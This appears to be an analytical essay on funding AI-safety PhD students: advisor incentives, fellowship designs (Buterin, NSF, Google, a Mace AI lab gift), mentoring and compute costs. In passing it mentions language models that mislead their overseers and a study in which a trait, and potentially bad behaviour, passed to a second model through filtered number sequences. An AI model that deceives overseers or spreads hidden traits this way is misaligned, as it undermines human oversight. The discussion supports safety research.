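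Some students have added safety-minded advisors more directly, by becoming professors. Steinhardt now supervises Buterin fellows at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute lists 11 safety papers from Zhijing Jin's laboratory in Toronto. This doesn't show that either of them moved an advisor towards safety, but a funder that wants more professors to supervise safety research may care more about how many do than about how they came to the subject.

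### Why else might an advisor take up safety?

The timing of most safety fellowships makes it hard to detect whether fellows influenced their advisors. The first Buterin fellows started in 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year. Language models soon became a central subject in AI, and many researchers who had never written about safety began to study how these models mislead people or can be made to misbehave. An advisor who took on a fellow in 2022 and published on such problems in 2024 might have done so without the fellow.

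This can't explain Liang's first safety grants, which came well before 2022. But robustness was already a growing subject when he and Steinhardt worked on it, and the later boom could account for some of his work since.

Advisors may also choose students who share an interest they already have. A professor who has been reading about AI risk for a year but has published nothing on it would look mainstream, and would be unusually pleased to hear from a student with a safety fellowship. Their first joint paper would then look like the student's influence, even though the professor was already interested. The Buterin fellowship makes this more likely, because an advisor has to confirm support for the safety research before the student receives the money. There is less reason to suspect this with Liang, whose first papers with Steinhardt were about something else.

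When a fellow has two advisors, one advisor's move towards safety may be due to the other advisor rather than the fellow. Kayo Yin's advisors at Berkeley are Steinhardt and Dan Klein, who works on language. In 2025, Klein wrote a paper with Steinhardt and Anca Dragan, another safety researcher at Berkeley, on teaching language models to describe their uncertainty, according to ML Anthology. Yin was not a co-author. If Klein moves further towards safety, it would be hard to separate Yin's influence from Steinhardt's and Dragan's.

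The money may also have gone to the advisor directly. Liang's first grant from the Future of Life Institute and his three from Open Philanthropy up to 2021 total about $3.1 million. They cover about 2015 to late 2024 almost without a gap, so we can't tell whether he would have kept working on the subject without them. Steinhardt may have interested him in it and the grants sustained that interest, or the prospect of grants may have been enough on its own.

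A better test would compare advisors who had a safety fellow with similar professors in the same departments who didn't. Researchers could measure the share of each professor's papers on safety before and after the fellow arrived, leaving out papers the fellow co-wrote. If the fellows' advisors moved further towards safety than their colleagues did, the general turn to language models couldn't be the whole explanation. About 28 fellows in the Buterin and Open Philanthropy programs had a mainstream advisor, which is too few to detect a small effect but might be enough to detect a large one.

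### One advisor's comment from the NSF survey

The evidence from other sciences is a comment by one advisor in Graddy-Reed and colleagues' survey of NSF fellows, honorable mentions and their advisors, who called a student's fellowship a "hugely productive opportunity to branch out my research in a new direction".

This is a first-hand account, which we lack for Liang. It is also plausible, because good results from a fellow's project can support a grant application in the new area.

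But this is a single anonymous comment. The advisor doesn't say what the new direction was, whether the student suggested it or the advisor had already wanted to try it, or whether the laboratory kept it up. Graddy-Reed and colleagues used these comments only to explore the subject, and they also quote a fellow whose department, by contrast, "was not supportive of my proposal".

### How much does it cost to change a scientist's topic?

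Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied the question with much better data in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), though he looked at professors who receive grants rather than advisors with funded students. He used records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also sets money aside for topics it chooses, such as brain tumors in children. A typical competition for this money offers $2 million to $3 million.

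Myers compared each scientist's earlier publications with the aims of these competitions, then looked at who applied. The further a scientist's work is from the topic, the more they give up by applying, because they have to learn new methods or drop promising projects. If scientists apply for distant topics only when a lot of money is on offer, Myers can infer from their choices how much they need in return for changing direction. The model also accounts for scientists considering their likely competitors.

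Getting scientists to change their research is expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30 percent change, measured by how much a new project differs from their past work. Changes of this size are common in the data. The abstract of an earlier draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that a change of one standard deviation, which is fairly small, takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure and says only that even a small change requires a substantial amount of funding.

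*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that larger budgets attracted more applicants, but that money mattered much less than how close the topic was to a scientist's existing work. Being in the top percentile for similarity affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers then asked whether winning these grants changed what scientists worked on. Winners may simply be better scientists than losers, so he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

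These results are discouraging for anyone hoping that a fellowship will redirect a whole research group. At Open Philanthropy's budgets per fellow, $4 million would have paid for 14 to 24 fellows. The effect faded after four or five years, which is about the length of a PhD. An advisor could publish on safety while the fellow was there and then return to the old topic, and a count of joint papers would not show the switch back.

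A fellow asks for a smaller change than NIH did, however. The advisor has to supervise only one student on a new topic, and the rest of the group can carry on as before. The student does most of the reading and makes most of the early mistakes, so by the end of the PhD the advisor may have learned a new subject with fairly little effort. Moving between topics may also be easier in AI than in medicine, where a laboratory might need different equipment or animals. Myers suggests that targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

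The finding about similarity is probably the most useful one for a student choosing an advisor. A professor who already studies why models fail on unfamiliar data, as Liang did by 2015, can take up a safety question without changing topics much. The change is much larger for a professor who designs faster chips, and a student with outside funding makes it only a little easier.

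## What can funding not do when the advisor is not interested?

A professor who designs faster chips may agree to supervise an AI safety student who costs the professor nothing. The student then has an income and permission to work on the topic, but still needs several things that advisors normally provide and a stipend can't buy. An outside mentor (an experienced safety researcher who works elsewhere) can provide some of them.

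| What the student needs | Can a fellowship provide it? | Can an outside mentor provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular feedback | No | Yes, while the mentor has time |
| Judgment about which problems are worth pursuing | No | Yes, often better than an advisor from another field |
| Collaborators | Partly, through travel money and events | Partly, through introductions |
| Computing power | Enough for small experiments | Sometimes, through an employer or program |
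| Approval of the thesis | No | No |
| Reference letters | No | Partly |

These answers are judgments. Nobody appears to have compared safety fellows who had an interested advisor with fellows who didn't.

### Feedback, judgment and collaborators

An advisor from another branch of AI can give good feedback on much of a safety project. They can spot a badly designed experiment or point out that the result has already been published. They are less able to judge whether the problem matters for safety. Suppose a student finds a way to make a language model admit more often that it is unsure. An advisor who works on language could say whether the method is new and whether it beats earlier ones. But they may never have considered whether the method would still work on a model that had learned to mislead its overseers, and the answer could decide whether the project deserves two more years.

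An outside mentor can help most with this kind of judgment, and some PhD students already look for one. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd, who helps run the mentoring program MATS, counts 11 students partway through a PhD among the 90 participants in one 2024 round. Some of the 11 may also have had advisors established in AI safety, so the figure doesn't show how many were making up for an uninterested advisor.

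Plenty of researchers seem willing to mentor, since 115 people applied to do so in the summer 2025 round. Good management is harder to find. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) described research management as a substantial bottleneck, because it takes both some knowledge of safety research and experience managing people. Noticing that a student's project has stalled takes much the same skills.

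Mentors also have less reason than advisors to keep helping a student for the whole PhD. Universities judge professors partly by what their students achieve, so even an indifferent advisor benefits when a fellow does well. A mentor can change jobs or lose interest, and most mentoring programs last only months.

Students usually find collaborators through their advisor's research group. Graddy-Reed and colleagues warn that in fields where people mostly work in teams, a fellow with an independent project can become disconnected from the group and its shared facilities. In their survey, the NSF fellow whose department didn't support the proposal also reported no peer support or networking among the award winners, "so it felt isolating".

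This fellow had three years of funding and was still isolated. But the comment attributes this to a lack of contact with other fellows and doesn't mention the advisor, so a funder could have fixed part of the problem. The Buterin fellowship invites its fellows to events, but meeting other fellows occasionally is a poor substitute for having somebody at the next desk who understands the project.

The isolated fellow was not typical, since most comments in the survey were positive. But a safety student in a department where nobody else studies safety is probably at greater risk of isolation than the average NSF fellow, because they have less to discuss with their colleagues.

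### Computing power

The Buterin fellowship's $10,000 research fund has to cover travel as well as computing. The AI company Anthropic runs a fellowship that gives safety researchers about $15,000 a month each for computing, along with close mentorship from its staff. The program provides four months of full-time research, according to the University of Chicago's listing for students, so a whole project could use about $60,000 of computing, or six times the Buterin fund.

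At $15,000 a month, the Buterin fund would last 20 days. If the institute still paid $10,000 every year, as announced for the first round, five years of payments would last a little over three months. The $7,000 a year that the Cooperative AI Foundation now offers would last two weeks, and it must also cover conferences.

One project from the Anthropic program shows where the money can go. The researchers used a model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on those numbers, it developed the same preference. Bad behavior could spread the same way, even after strict filtering of the data, but only if both models had started as copies of the same base model. To establish that last condition, researchers have to repeat the training with different pairs of models, and each repetition adds to the cost.

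A typical safety experiment by a PhD student could easily cost much less than the $15,000, which is a monthly budget from a company that can afford to be generous. Anthropic's fellows also work full-time on research, whereas a PhD student may have classes. According to Anthropic's 2026 job posting, the fellows mostly use open models and publicly available services, so they aren't paying to train giant models from scratch.

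At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for one high-end chip, the $10,000 fund pays for 4,000 hours, or eight chips running day and night for about three weeks. A student could retrain a small open model many times with that. Testing how an existing model responds to a few thousand questions would usually cost far less. But a student who planned to retrain large models repeatedly over five years would need another source of computing power, and the obvious one is the advisor's group.

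An indifferent advisor might let the student use the group's machines only when nobody else wants them. Even an enthusiastic one may be unable to pay for computing, because the federal cost rules apply to it as well as to wages. Machines owned by the university or donated by a company are easier to share. The student can also choose a topic that needs less computing, such as theory, but then the budget restricts the research much as an advisor's grant would.

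A fellowship doesn't fix shortages at the university either, and even a student with an outstanding safety advisor can lack basic facilities. In November 2021, Rachel Freedman, a PhD student at CHAI in Berkeley, spoke on a panel organized by AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field. Freedman said that the department had been short of desks for a while and had had no usable Wi-Fi for most of that semester. Students at richer universities such as Stanford had fared better during the pandemic.

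### Approval of the thesis and reference letters

In the United States, a committee of professors usually decides whether a thesis passes, and the advisor normally sits on it. In Britain, examiners other than the supervisor usually decide, but the supervisor often helps to choose them and tells the student when the thesis is ready. An outside mentor may be able to join an American committee as an extra member, but can't normally take the advisor's place.

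An indifferent advisor is unlikely to block a competent thesis made up of published experiments. The risk is greater for conceptual work, such as defining what it would mean for an AI system to keep the same goals while its understanding of the world changes. If nobody on the committee knows the subject, it may be unable to tell whether the student has made progress. A second advisor at the same university could help, if the first doesn't object.

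A mentor can also write a reference letter, which for some jobs may help more than the advisor's. A safety organization would probably learn more from a safety researcher who worked with the student than from an advisor who designs chips and barely followed the project. Freedman, who had little technical coursework, applied for PhDs with letters from technical researchers and asked them to emphasize technical knowledge. The same approach could work after a PhD, but a university hiring a professor would probably wonder why the candidate's advisor hadn't written a letter.

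### Which advisors does money help with?

Money helps most with an advisor who is interested in safety but has no grant for it, as the worked example showed. Even an interested professor who has never worked on safety may need a year or two to learn which problems are worth pursuing, and the student would benefit from an outside mentor in the meantime.

An indifferent but permissive advisor will let the student work on safety if it causes no trouble. The fellowship helps the student get permission, but the advisor may supervise them less. The indifferent advisor in the worked example would accept the fellow after all if the advisor could get away with spending less than half the usual time on supervision.

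Some people consider a hands-off advisor an advantage. In 2024, Kidd quoted with approval a description of an exploratory safety PhD in which the student has guaranteed funding for three to five years and can work on almost anything. That would be long enough to try at least two ambitious and risky research programs.

Freedman described something similar at CHAI, where PhD students had a lot of freedom to set their own agendas. But CHAI students are surrounded by other people who work on safety and can point out an obvious flaw in an idea over lunch. A student with an indifferent advisor in an ordinary department may have just as much freedom but nobody nearby to ask, so for this student a fellowship probably works well only with an outside mentor or a few interested colleagues.

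A hostile advisor thinks AI safety is a waste of time, or worse. David Krueger said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to suspicion of somebody who is "trying to recruit you to their religion". Funding the student doesn't answer this objection, because the advisor objects to the subject rather than the cost.

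Students are probably less likely to meet an uninterested advisor now. Transformer reports that safety research is gaining ground as more people take the idea of transformative AI seriously. Freedman had noticed by 2021 that it had become more acceptable to do safety work in groups that weren't set up for it.

A portable fellowship helps a student with a hostile advisor mainly by making it easier to leave. The award moves with the student, although a Buterin fellow's new advisor has to give the usual confirmation. It isn't clear how long the Future of Life Institute would keep paying a fellow between advisors. The student still has to find another professor, and may lose months of work and a reference letter.

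### Can an advisor's promise be trusted?

Buterin fellows need confirmation from an advisor, which should rule out most advisors who are openly hostile. It is less useful for telling an interested advisor from an indifferent one who would like a student they don't have to pay for.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who posts as TsviBT, made this criticism on LessWrong in 2024, in a discussion about which researchers AI safety organizations wanted to hire. The discussion turned to how funders could support young people with untested ideas. Kidd, who can also make grants through the funding platform Manifund, pointed out that an exploratory PhD would give such people years of support, and offered to consider applications.

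Benson-Tilsen thought the confirmation was a reasonable and perhaps necessary requirement, but saw a serious problem with it, because professors have an incentive to be dishonest when a promise brings them money for a student. Benson-Tilsen knew about a dozen professors on the institute's faculty list at least slightly, and perhaps one or two of them would gladly support a student doing truly exploratory work. Students might also be unable to tell which ones.

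An advisor may be tempted to make an insincere promise because, as in the worked example, the advisor gains most from a fellow who works on the advisor's grant. The Buterin fellowship's conditions and yearly reports would prevent an advisor from openly breaking the promise for long. But the advisor could press for a day or two of grant work each week, and a student who needs the advisor's approval to graduate might be reluctant to complain.

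Benson-Tilsen called the estimate a guess and invited others to supply better data. The standard was also demanding, because Benson-Tilsen used "exploratory work" to mean a search for new approaches to the central problems of alignment, which might produce nothing publishable for years. Many safety students do experiments on existing models, which fit more easily into an ordinary computer science PhD. A professor might sincerely support those experiments and still be impatient with a student who spent two years thinking about the nature of minds. There seems to be no public case of an advisor confirming support for a Buterin fellow and then withdrawing it, although a student in that position would have good reasons to keep quiet.

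Another participant in the discussion had also gone through the institute's list and could recommend three or four professors for exploratory work, if they agreed to its aims at the start and didn't insist on publications. About ten more seemed passable. The participant thought most of the rest had written nothing to suggest they knew what the central problems were. Both critics rated Krueger among the most promising supervisors, so their estimates are closer than their numbers make them look. But these are still two people's impressions, and both had the same unusual kind of student in mind.

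The disagreement is partly about how an advisor's incentives affect research. The description of a PhD that Kidd quoted counts it as a benefit that advisors want their students to publish well-regarded papers and get good jobs, because this gives advisors a reason to help. Benson-Tilsen worried about the same incentive, because a student looking for a new approach would have to ignore the opinions of the people judging the work. Even an advisor who cares a good deal about a student's career can push the student towards a less risky topic.

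Kidd replied that removing the advisor might not solve the problem either. Kidd wasn't sure that funders, even with far more money to give away, should give promising young researchers one to three years of income with no questions asked. The researchers might not achieve much without mentors, a way to tell whether their ideas are good and, for some projects, access to the most advanced models.

Kidd runs a mentoring program and so has a reason to favor mentoring, but has also accepted part of the criticism. In a separate comment, Kidd called good mentors and critical peers incredibly valuable to new researchers, but agreed that new researchers shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. Kidd wanted some of them to have one or two years to explore without a six-month grant deadline. Both sides therefore want longer funding with fewer conditions, and mainly disagree about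 how much guidance should come with it.

Outside mentors may be hardest to find for the students who need them most. Kidd said in the 2024 discussion that theoretical work on the foundations of intelligent agents was especially short of good mentors. If Benson-Tilsen is right about professors, a student in this area will have trouble finding either an interested advisor or an outside mentor to make up for an uninterested one.

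### How students cope

Three other students, Stephen Casper, Lewis Hammond and Pablo Moreno, joined Freedman on the 2021 panel. Much of their advice was for people who couldn't find, or didn't need, an advisor in AI safety. Moreno was at a university where hardly anyone knew about the subject. Freedman was already at CHAI, and Casper became a Buterin fellow with an advisor established in AI safety, so their advice on managing without such an advisor is based less on experience.

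The panel also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and it is probably easier now to find a professor with related interests. No student seems to have published a similar account in 2025 or 2026 of doing safety research with an uninterested advisor.

**A good advisor matters more than a safety label.** Moreno's first advice was to find a good supervisor, because this strongly affects whether a student gets enough support and avoids burning out. A student should also look for someone who is open to new topics and would let them go to safety camps and conferences. Moreno suggested asking the professor's current students how happy they are and how much freedom they have. This takes only a few emails and may reveal more than a signed confirmation.

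Casper thought students could put too much weight on finding an advisor who works explicitly on safety. In Casper's view, safety papers often differ from other papers on deep networks mainly in framing and emphasis. If so, a student loses little by working with a good mainstream advisor. A student who shares Benson-Tilsen's view that the central problems need quite different research would expect to lose much more. Either way, a student with a mainstream advisor has to learn from somebody else which questions matter for safety.

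A group whose students work on a broad range of topics can provide collaborators even if the professor has no interest in safety. Casper thought applicants paid too little attention to this, and Hammond regretted not thinking about it more before starting a PhD. When a professor is very busy or well known, postdocs and other senior members may do most of the supervision. But a postdoc who was the main reason to join a group could easily leave before the student starts writing the thesis.

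Casper said students could often present safety questions as near-term problems, and advised them to be as good at talking about self-driving cars or biased models as about artificial general intelligence. Freedman recommended pitching a project as an extension of the professor's recent work. For example, a student who wanted to study how models mislead people could pitch a professor of medical AI a project on why a diagnostic system sometimes gives a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

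This approach can change the research. Once the project is about medical explanations, the advisor and reviewers will judge it by whether it helps doctors, and the student may end up choosing experiments for that purpose. The approach also works better with an NSF fellowship than a Buterin one, because a Buterin fellow needs the advisor's confirmation and so can't leave the long-term motivation out of the conversation.

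Students can work with people elsewhere. Casper had written two papers with a co-author without ever meeting them, and thought the pandemic had probably made such collaborations easier. Students could also publish a survey paper or post an idea on LessWrong, where a good post can influence what other researchers work on. Spending one day a week on this over a five-year PhD adds up to a full working year, and if the advisor expects all of the student's time, it has to come out of evenings and weekends. The thesis committee may not give credit for it.

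A full-time outside program provides closer help but takes the student away from the PhD. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and the student would probably need the university's permission to be away. It pays $3,850 a week in the United States, or about $65,000 in total, compared with a Buterin stipend of $40,000 a year. It also provides mentors and far more computing power, but only for a project that fits the company's research priorities.

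**Some students leave safety until later.** Hammond knew several people who cared about safety but were doing PhDs on other AI topics so that they would be well placed to work on safety afterwards. Moreno suggested that a student with little chance to study safety directly could pick a supervisor who would teach them useful skills, such as how to work with large language models.

Students who put off safety research until after the PhD lose several years of it, and their interests may have changed by then. They can't use a Buterin fellowship, but they could use an NSF fellowship. Planning to switch to safety late in the PhD is also risky, especially in Britain, where PhDs are shorter than in the United States. In 2021, Hammond was about halfway through a PhD, already thought it was much too short, and was finding it very hard to extend.

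## Should funders pay the student or the advisor, and when?

A funder that wants PhD students to work on AI safety can give the money to the student, give it to a professor, or let universities decide which students get it. If the funder already knows professors who want to do safety research but can't pay for students, funding them directly is simple and probably works well. If it wants to reach professors it doesn't know, a full award to the student is more likely to work, as long as the student gets it before choosing an advisor.

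This is a judgment about how the programs work, since nobody appears to have tested the designs against each other.

### Who gets to choose?

| | Full award to the student | Top-up or research budget | University nomination | Gift to a named lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | NSF, Buterin | Cooperative AI Foundation | Google, in the US | Mace AI |
| Who picks the student? | Funder | Funder | University, then Google | Probably the lab |
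| Who picks the advisor? | Student, if the professor agrees | Student, if somebody else pays the stipend | Student, usually before the award | Donor |
| Who keeps the money if they part? | Student, within the funder's rules | The stipend may stay behind | Unclear | Probably the lab |

The bottom row matters most for leverage. In the earlier worked example, an interested advisor gains $30,000 a year from a fellow who works on safety. The advisor would gain the same amount if a donor gave the lab $100,000 a year to support a safety student, so both designs give the advisor the same reason to say yes. If the two later fall out over the topic, a student with a portable award can take the money to another professor, whereas a student paid from a gift to the lab loses that funding by leaving, and the advisor can hire somebody else.

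A gift to the University of Virginia is an example of the lab design. In October 2026, Mace AI, a company that tests other companies' AI agents for weaknesses, announced that it was funding a doctoral student in the university's Aikyam Lab (Mace AI, 2026). The lab, led by assistant professor Chirag Agarwal, studies how AI systems reach decisions and whether people can trust them. The company calls the gift a fellowship, but a student can use it only in that lab.

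The UVA fellowship covers the 2026–27 academic year and can be renewed, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026). A PhD takes much longer, so the student will need a renewal or other support from the lab. Agarwal said the gift would help expand the lab's work. Agarwal already worked on safety, so the gift doesn't bring a new professor into the field.

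Google's fellowship gives more of the choice to universities. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) announced 148 fellows and $13 million in funding on November 12. *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the fellows are in 38 countries and also get computing resources and mentoring from Google researchers. Funding averages about $88,000 per fellow but varies widely by region. Google pays up to $85,000 a year for two years in the US and Canada, while a fellow in East Asia gets $10,000 once.

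Students can't apply for Google's PhD fellowship themselves. An American or Canadian university may nominate up to four students, so they first have to compete within their university. The University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department could put forward only two students this year, and had to send their nominations to the university's graduate school before they went to Google (UW ECE, 2026). At Harvard, a faculty committee picks the nominees, according to Harvard Medical School's *Google PhD Fellowship* (2026).

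For an American nominee, the advisor must also write a recommendation and supply a short CV, and the department chair must sign a cover sheet. A safety student with a supportive advisor may do well under these rules. But a student who wants outside money to work on safety despite an indifferent advisor would need an enthusiastic letter from that advisor to win it.

Google's fellowship could still support students after their NSF funding runs out. American students must have finished their coursework before the Google fellowship begins, so its two years fall late in the PhD, when an NSF fellow may have used all three years of funding. Google excludes students who already have a comparable award from another company. Students with government or nonprofit funding remain eligible, so a student who won both fellowships could cover five years without an assistantship. But Google judges proposals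 partly on their relevance to its own research areas, which include the safety of AI systems.

A top-up or research budget gives the student the least power over the choice of advisor, because somebody else still pays the stipend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship now works this way, since it no longer pays living costs. This kind of funding is cheap, though, and a Buterin fellow's $40,000 stipend would cover five of the foundation's yearly fellowship budgets of $7,600 each, before equipment. It makes sense for students who already have an interested advisor and a secure income, and mainly need money for experiments.

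### The case for paying advisors

Professors should be good at picking students, because they read applications in their own field every year and live with a bad choice for about five years. The funder of a portable award has to judge the student from a proposal and some letters. The professors' advantage over the funder is smaller than this suggests, however, because a fellow also has to persuade a professor to take them.

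A stronger argument is that an advisor can build a group. Students in the same lab can share code and read each other's drafts, and if one drops out, the advisor can use the money for another. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, supported about three graduate students and a fifth of his research time. At 2019 costs, the same money would have paid for four or five Open Philanthropy fellows, but none of Liang's time.

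Paying the advisor may also get the student better training, which is one reading of the job figures in the NIH study.

All this assumes the funder can tell which professors are interested in safety. A professor might describe existing work as safety research to get a grant. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's worry about insincere promises applies even more strongly when the professor receives the money directly.

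A professor who is sincerely interested in safety can still use the gift for a student the lab would have hired anyway. The gift then frees other money, which may or may not go to safety. This risk is highest at labs that already do a lot of safety research, which are also the labs a funder can most easily identify as interested.

### The case for paying students

Students can search for advisors much more widely than a funder can, because a funder can give grants only to professors it knows about or who apply to it. The NSF fellow who ended up at Columbia emailed 45 professors in a few weeks. If 20 safety fellows did the same, they could make several hundred approaches in one admissions season, including to professors who would never have answered a call for safety proposals.

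This argument depends on there being many professors who would supervise a safety project but whom no safety funder has noticed. Students with portable awards could find them. If there are few, fellows will mostly join well-known professors, whom the funder could have paid directly. The Buterin fellows' choices don't settle how many there are, since students may prefer an expert even when they could have gone elsewhere.

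Funders could easily gauge hidden interest among professors by asking every applicant which professors they had approached, what each one said, and whether the answer changed when the student mentioned the money. They would learn more about this interest from even a few dozen replies than from the final list of fellows.

Reaching a new professor is also worth more if the professor keeps working on safety after the student leaves, but there is little evidence that students lead professors to do so.

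The White House has recently endorsed the general idea of giving students more choice. Its science office published *Science: A New Golden Age* in July 2026, and McKenzie (2026), in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*, describes the report as a complaint that American research centers too heavily on elite universities and fails individual researchers with bold ideas. The report praised NSF's fellowship but wanted to "further empower students to choose their universities and principal investigators", as Zhang reported. (A principal investigator is the professor in charge of a grant or lab.)

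Paying students can still concentrate money at famous universities. In 2015, the biologist Terry McGlynn counted 37 NSF fellowships for Harvard undergraduates and alumni, and 37 for the whole California State University system, which had almost 60 times as many undergraduates. Students at famous universities are better placed to win portable awards, and they often use them at other famous universities. A funder that wants to reach less obvious departments may have to favor students who plan to study there.

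### Why an early award gives more choice

McGlynn's count prompted the anthropologist John Hawks to write *How the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship is slowly turning into a dissertation grant* (2015). Hawks argued that the award's effect depends on when a student wins it. Students who win as they finish college can "choose the best faculty mentor from across the U.S." without worrying much about which department has money. Those who win in the second year of graduate school already have a mentor, who probably helped with the proposal. The fellowship then ties them more closely to that mentor and pays for a project the two have already planned.

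Hawks added that some graduate programs treated the awards as a bonus. When an existing student won one, the program could use the money it saved to admit more students. That may be good for the university, but it doesn't help the fellow find a different advisor.

The argument comes partly from experience, since another fellowship had let Hawks choose a university without regard to its funding. Hawks also checked the 27 winners from 2015 in biological anthropology and archaeology, and about 16 seemed to be in graduate school already. Hawks thought this share was far above the average for all fields, but it is close to the 58 percent that Bartolone and colleagues found in a survey of fellows from 1994 to 2011.

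The survey does support Hawks's view that awards were coming later. Of the fellows from 1994 to 1998, 56 percent were undergraduates when they won, compared with 33 percent of those from 2009 to 2011.

This also changes how to read the survey's finding that fellows and people with honorable mentions went to similar universities. In the group Bartolone and colleagues used to estimate the award's effects, 59 percent of fellows were already graduate students, so the money came too late to affect where most of them first enrolled. It could have mattered a lot to the other 41 percent and still made little difference to the average. A fairer test would compare only people who applied as undergraduates.

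NSF has since moved closer to what Hawks wanted. In 2016, it limited graduate students to a single application, in either their first or second year. Joan Ferrini-Mundy told universities in *Change in Eligibility to the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)* that this should bring in more undergraduates who had not yet committed to graduate school. In September 2025, NSF stopped accepting second-year students, with about six weeks' notice, according to The California Tech's *Sudden Changes to NSF's Graduate Fellowship Program* (2025).

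NSF's current call keeps that rule. People can apply every year from the end of college until they start graduate school. After they enroll in a graduate program for the first time, they get a single application and must use it within that year. Somebody who did a master's degree before starting a PhD is generally too late, which is awkward for students who discovered AI safety during the master's.

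First-year students still face a version of Hawks's problem, because they apply in October and hear in April, after most of a year at the university. The award can help them choose an advisor if their department lets students try several groups first. If a professor recruited them before they arrived, as often happens in computer science, they have probably already chosen.

Undergraduates also have a timing problem, because awards announced in April come late in the admissions season. NSF requires winners to enroll by that fall, so they can't wait a year and apply again with funding secured. A safety funder could let winners defer for a year, as Open Philanthropy did for Cassidy Laidlaw, though apparently not for this purpose. Alternatively, it could announce awards before Christmas, while professors are still deciding whom to admit.

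A late award can be good value for a funder that cares more about the topic than about the choice of advisor. The funder pays for two or three years of support instead of five, and by then the student has some research to show. The award can also pay for safety work that an advisor likes but can't charge to a grant.

### Can a funder do both?

**A student award with a small grant to the advisor.** This is a proposal with no known record in AI safety. In the worked example, an indifferent advisor loses 10 by supervising a fellow's safety project, so a payment of 15 would leave the advisor 5 better off. In the United States, where many professors are paid for nine months and have to find their own summer salary, the grant could cover part of that salary. A professor who earned $150,000 over nine months would need about $17,000 for one summer month, before benefits and overhead.

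The payment would get the student accepted, but it wouldn't make the advisor interested. The advisor would still gain more from grant work, so the funder would have to make both payments conditional on safety research. It could hold back part of the advisor's money until the student confirmed privately that the advisor was really supervising them.

The grant could pay for an interested professor's time to learn the subject. Myers, the economist who estimated the cost of changing a scientist's direction, wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to help scientists change their laboratory's focus. Open Philanthropy's earlier $25,000 planning grant to Liang came close to being one. A funder could offer the same kind of grant to any mainstream advisor who takes a fellow.

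**Funders could pair a student award with an outside mentor.** Google gives its fellows a mentor from Google Research, though the mentor may know nothing about AI safety. A safety funder could pay an experienced researcher to meet each fellow every two weeks, which would take 26 hours a year for hour-long meetings and perhaps twice that with reading. The mentoring should last for the whole PhD, unlike most mentoring programs.

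NSF and Buterin fellows already have the right to move their awards, within limits. A donor could add a similar right to a gift like Mace AI's by paying the lab at first but promising that the student could take the rest of the money to another safety project. No donor is known to have tried this with a safety lab. The lab would find it harder to plan, so the donor might have to keep paying it for a few months after the student left.

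According to Zhang, NSF recently announced a pilot that will fund four-year PhDs jointly with universities and companies. That is a year more than its ordinary fellowship covers, which would shorten the funding gap at the end of a PhD. Whether students would gain any leverage depends on who selects them and whether they could take the money elsewhere, since a company that pays part of the cost may want a say in the topic.
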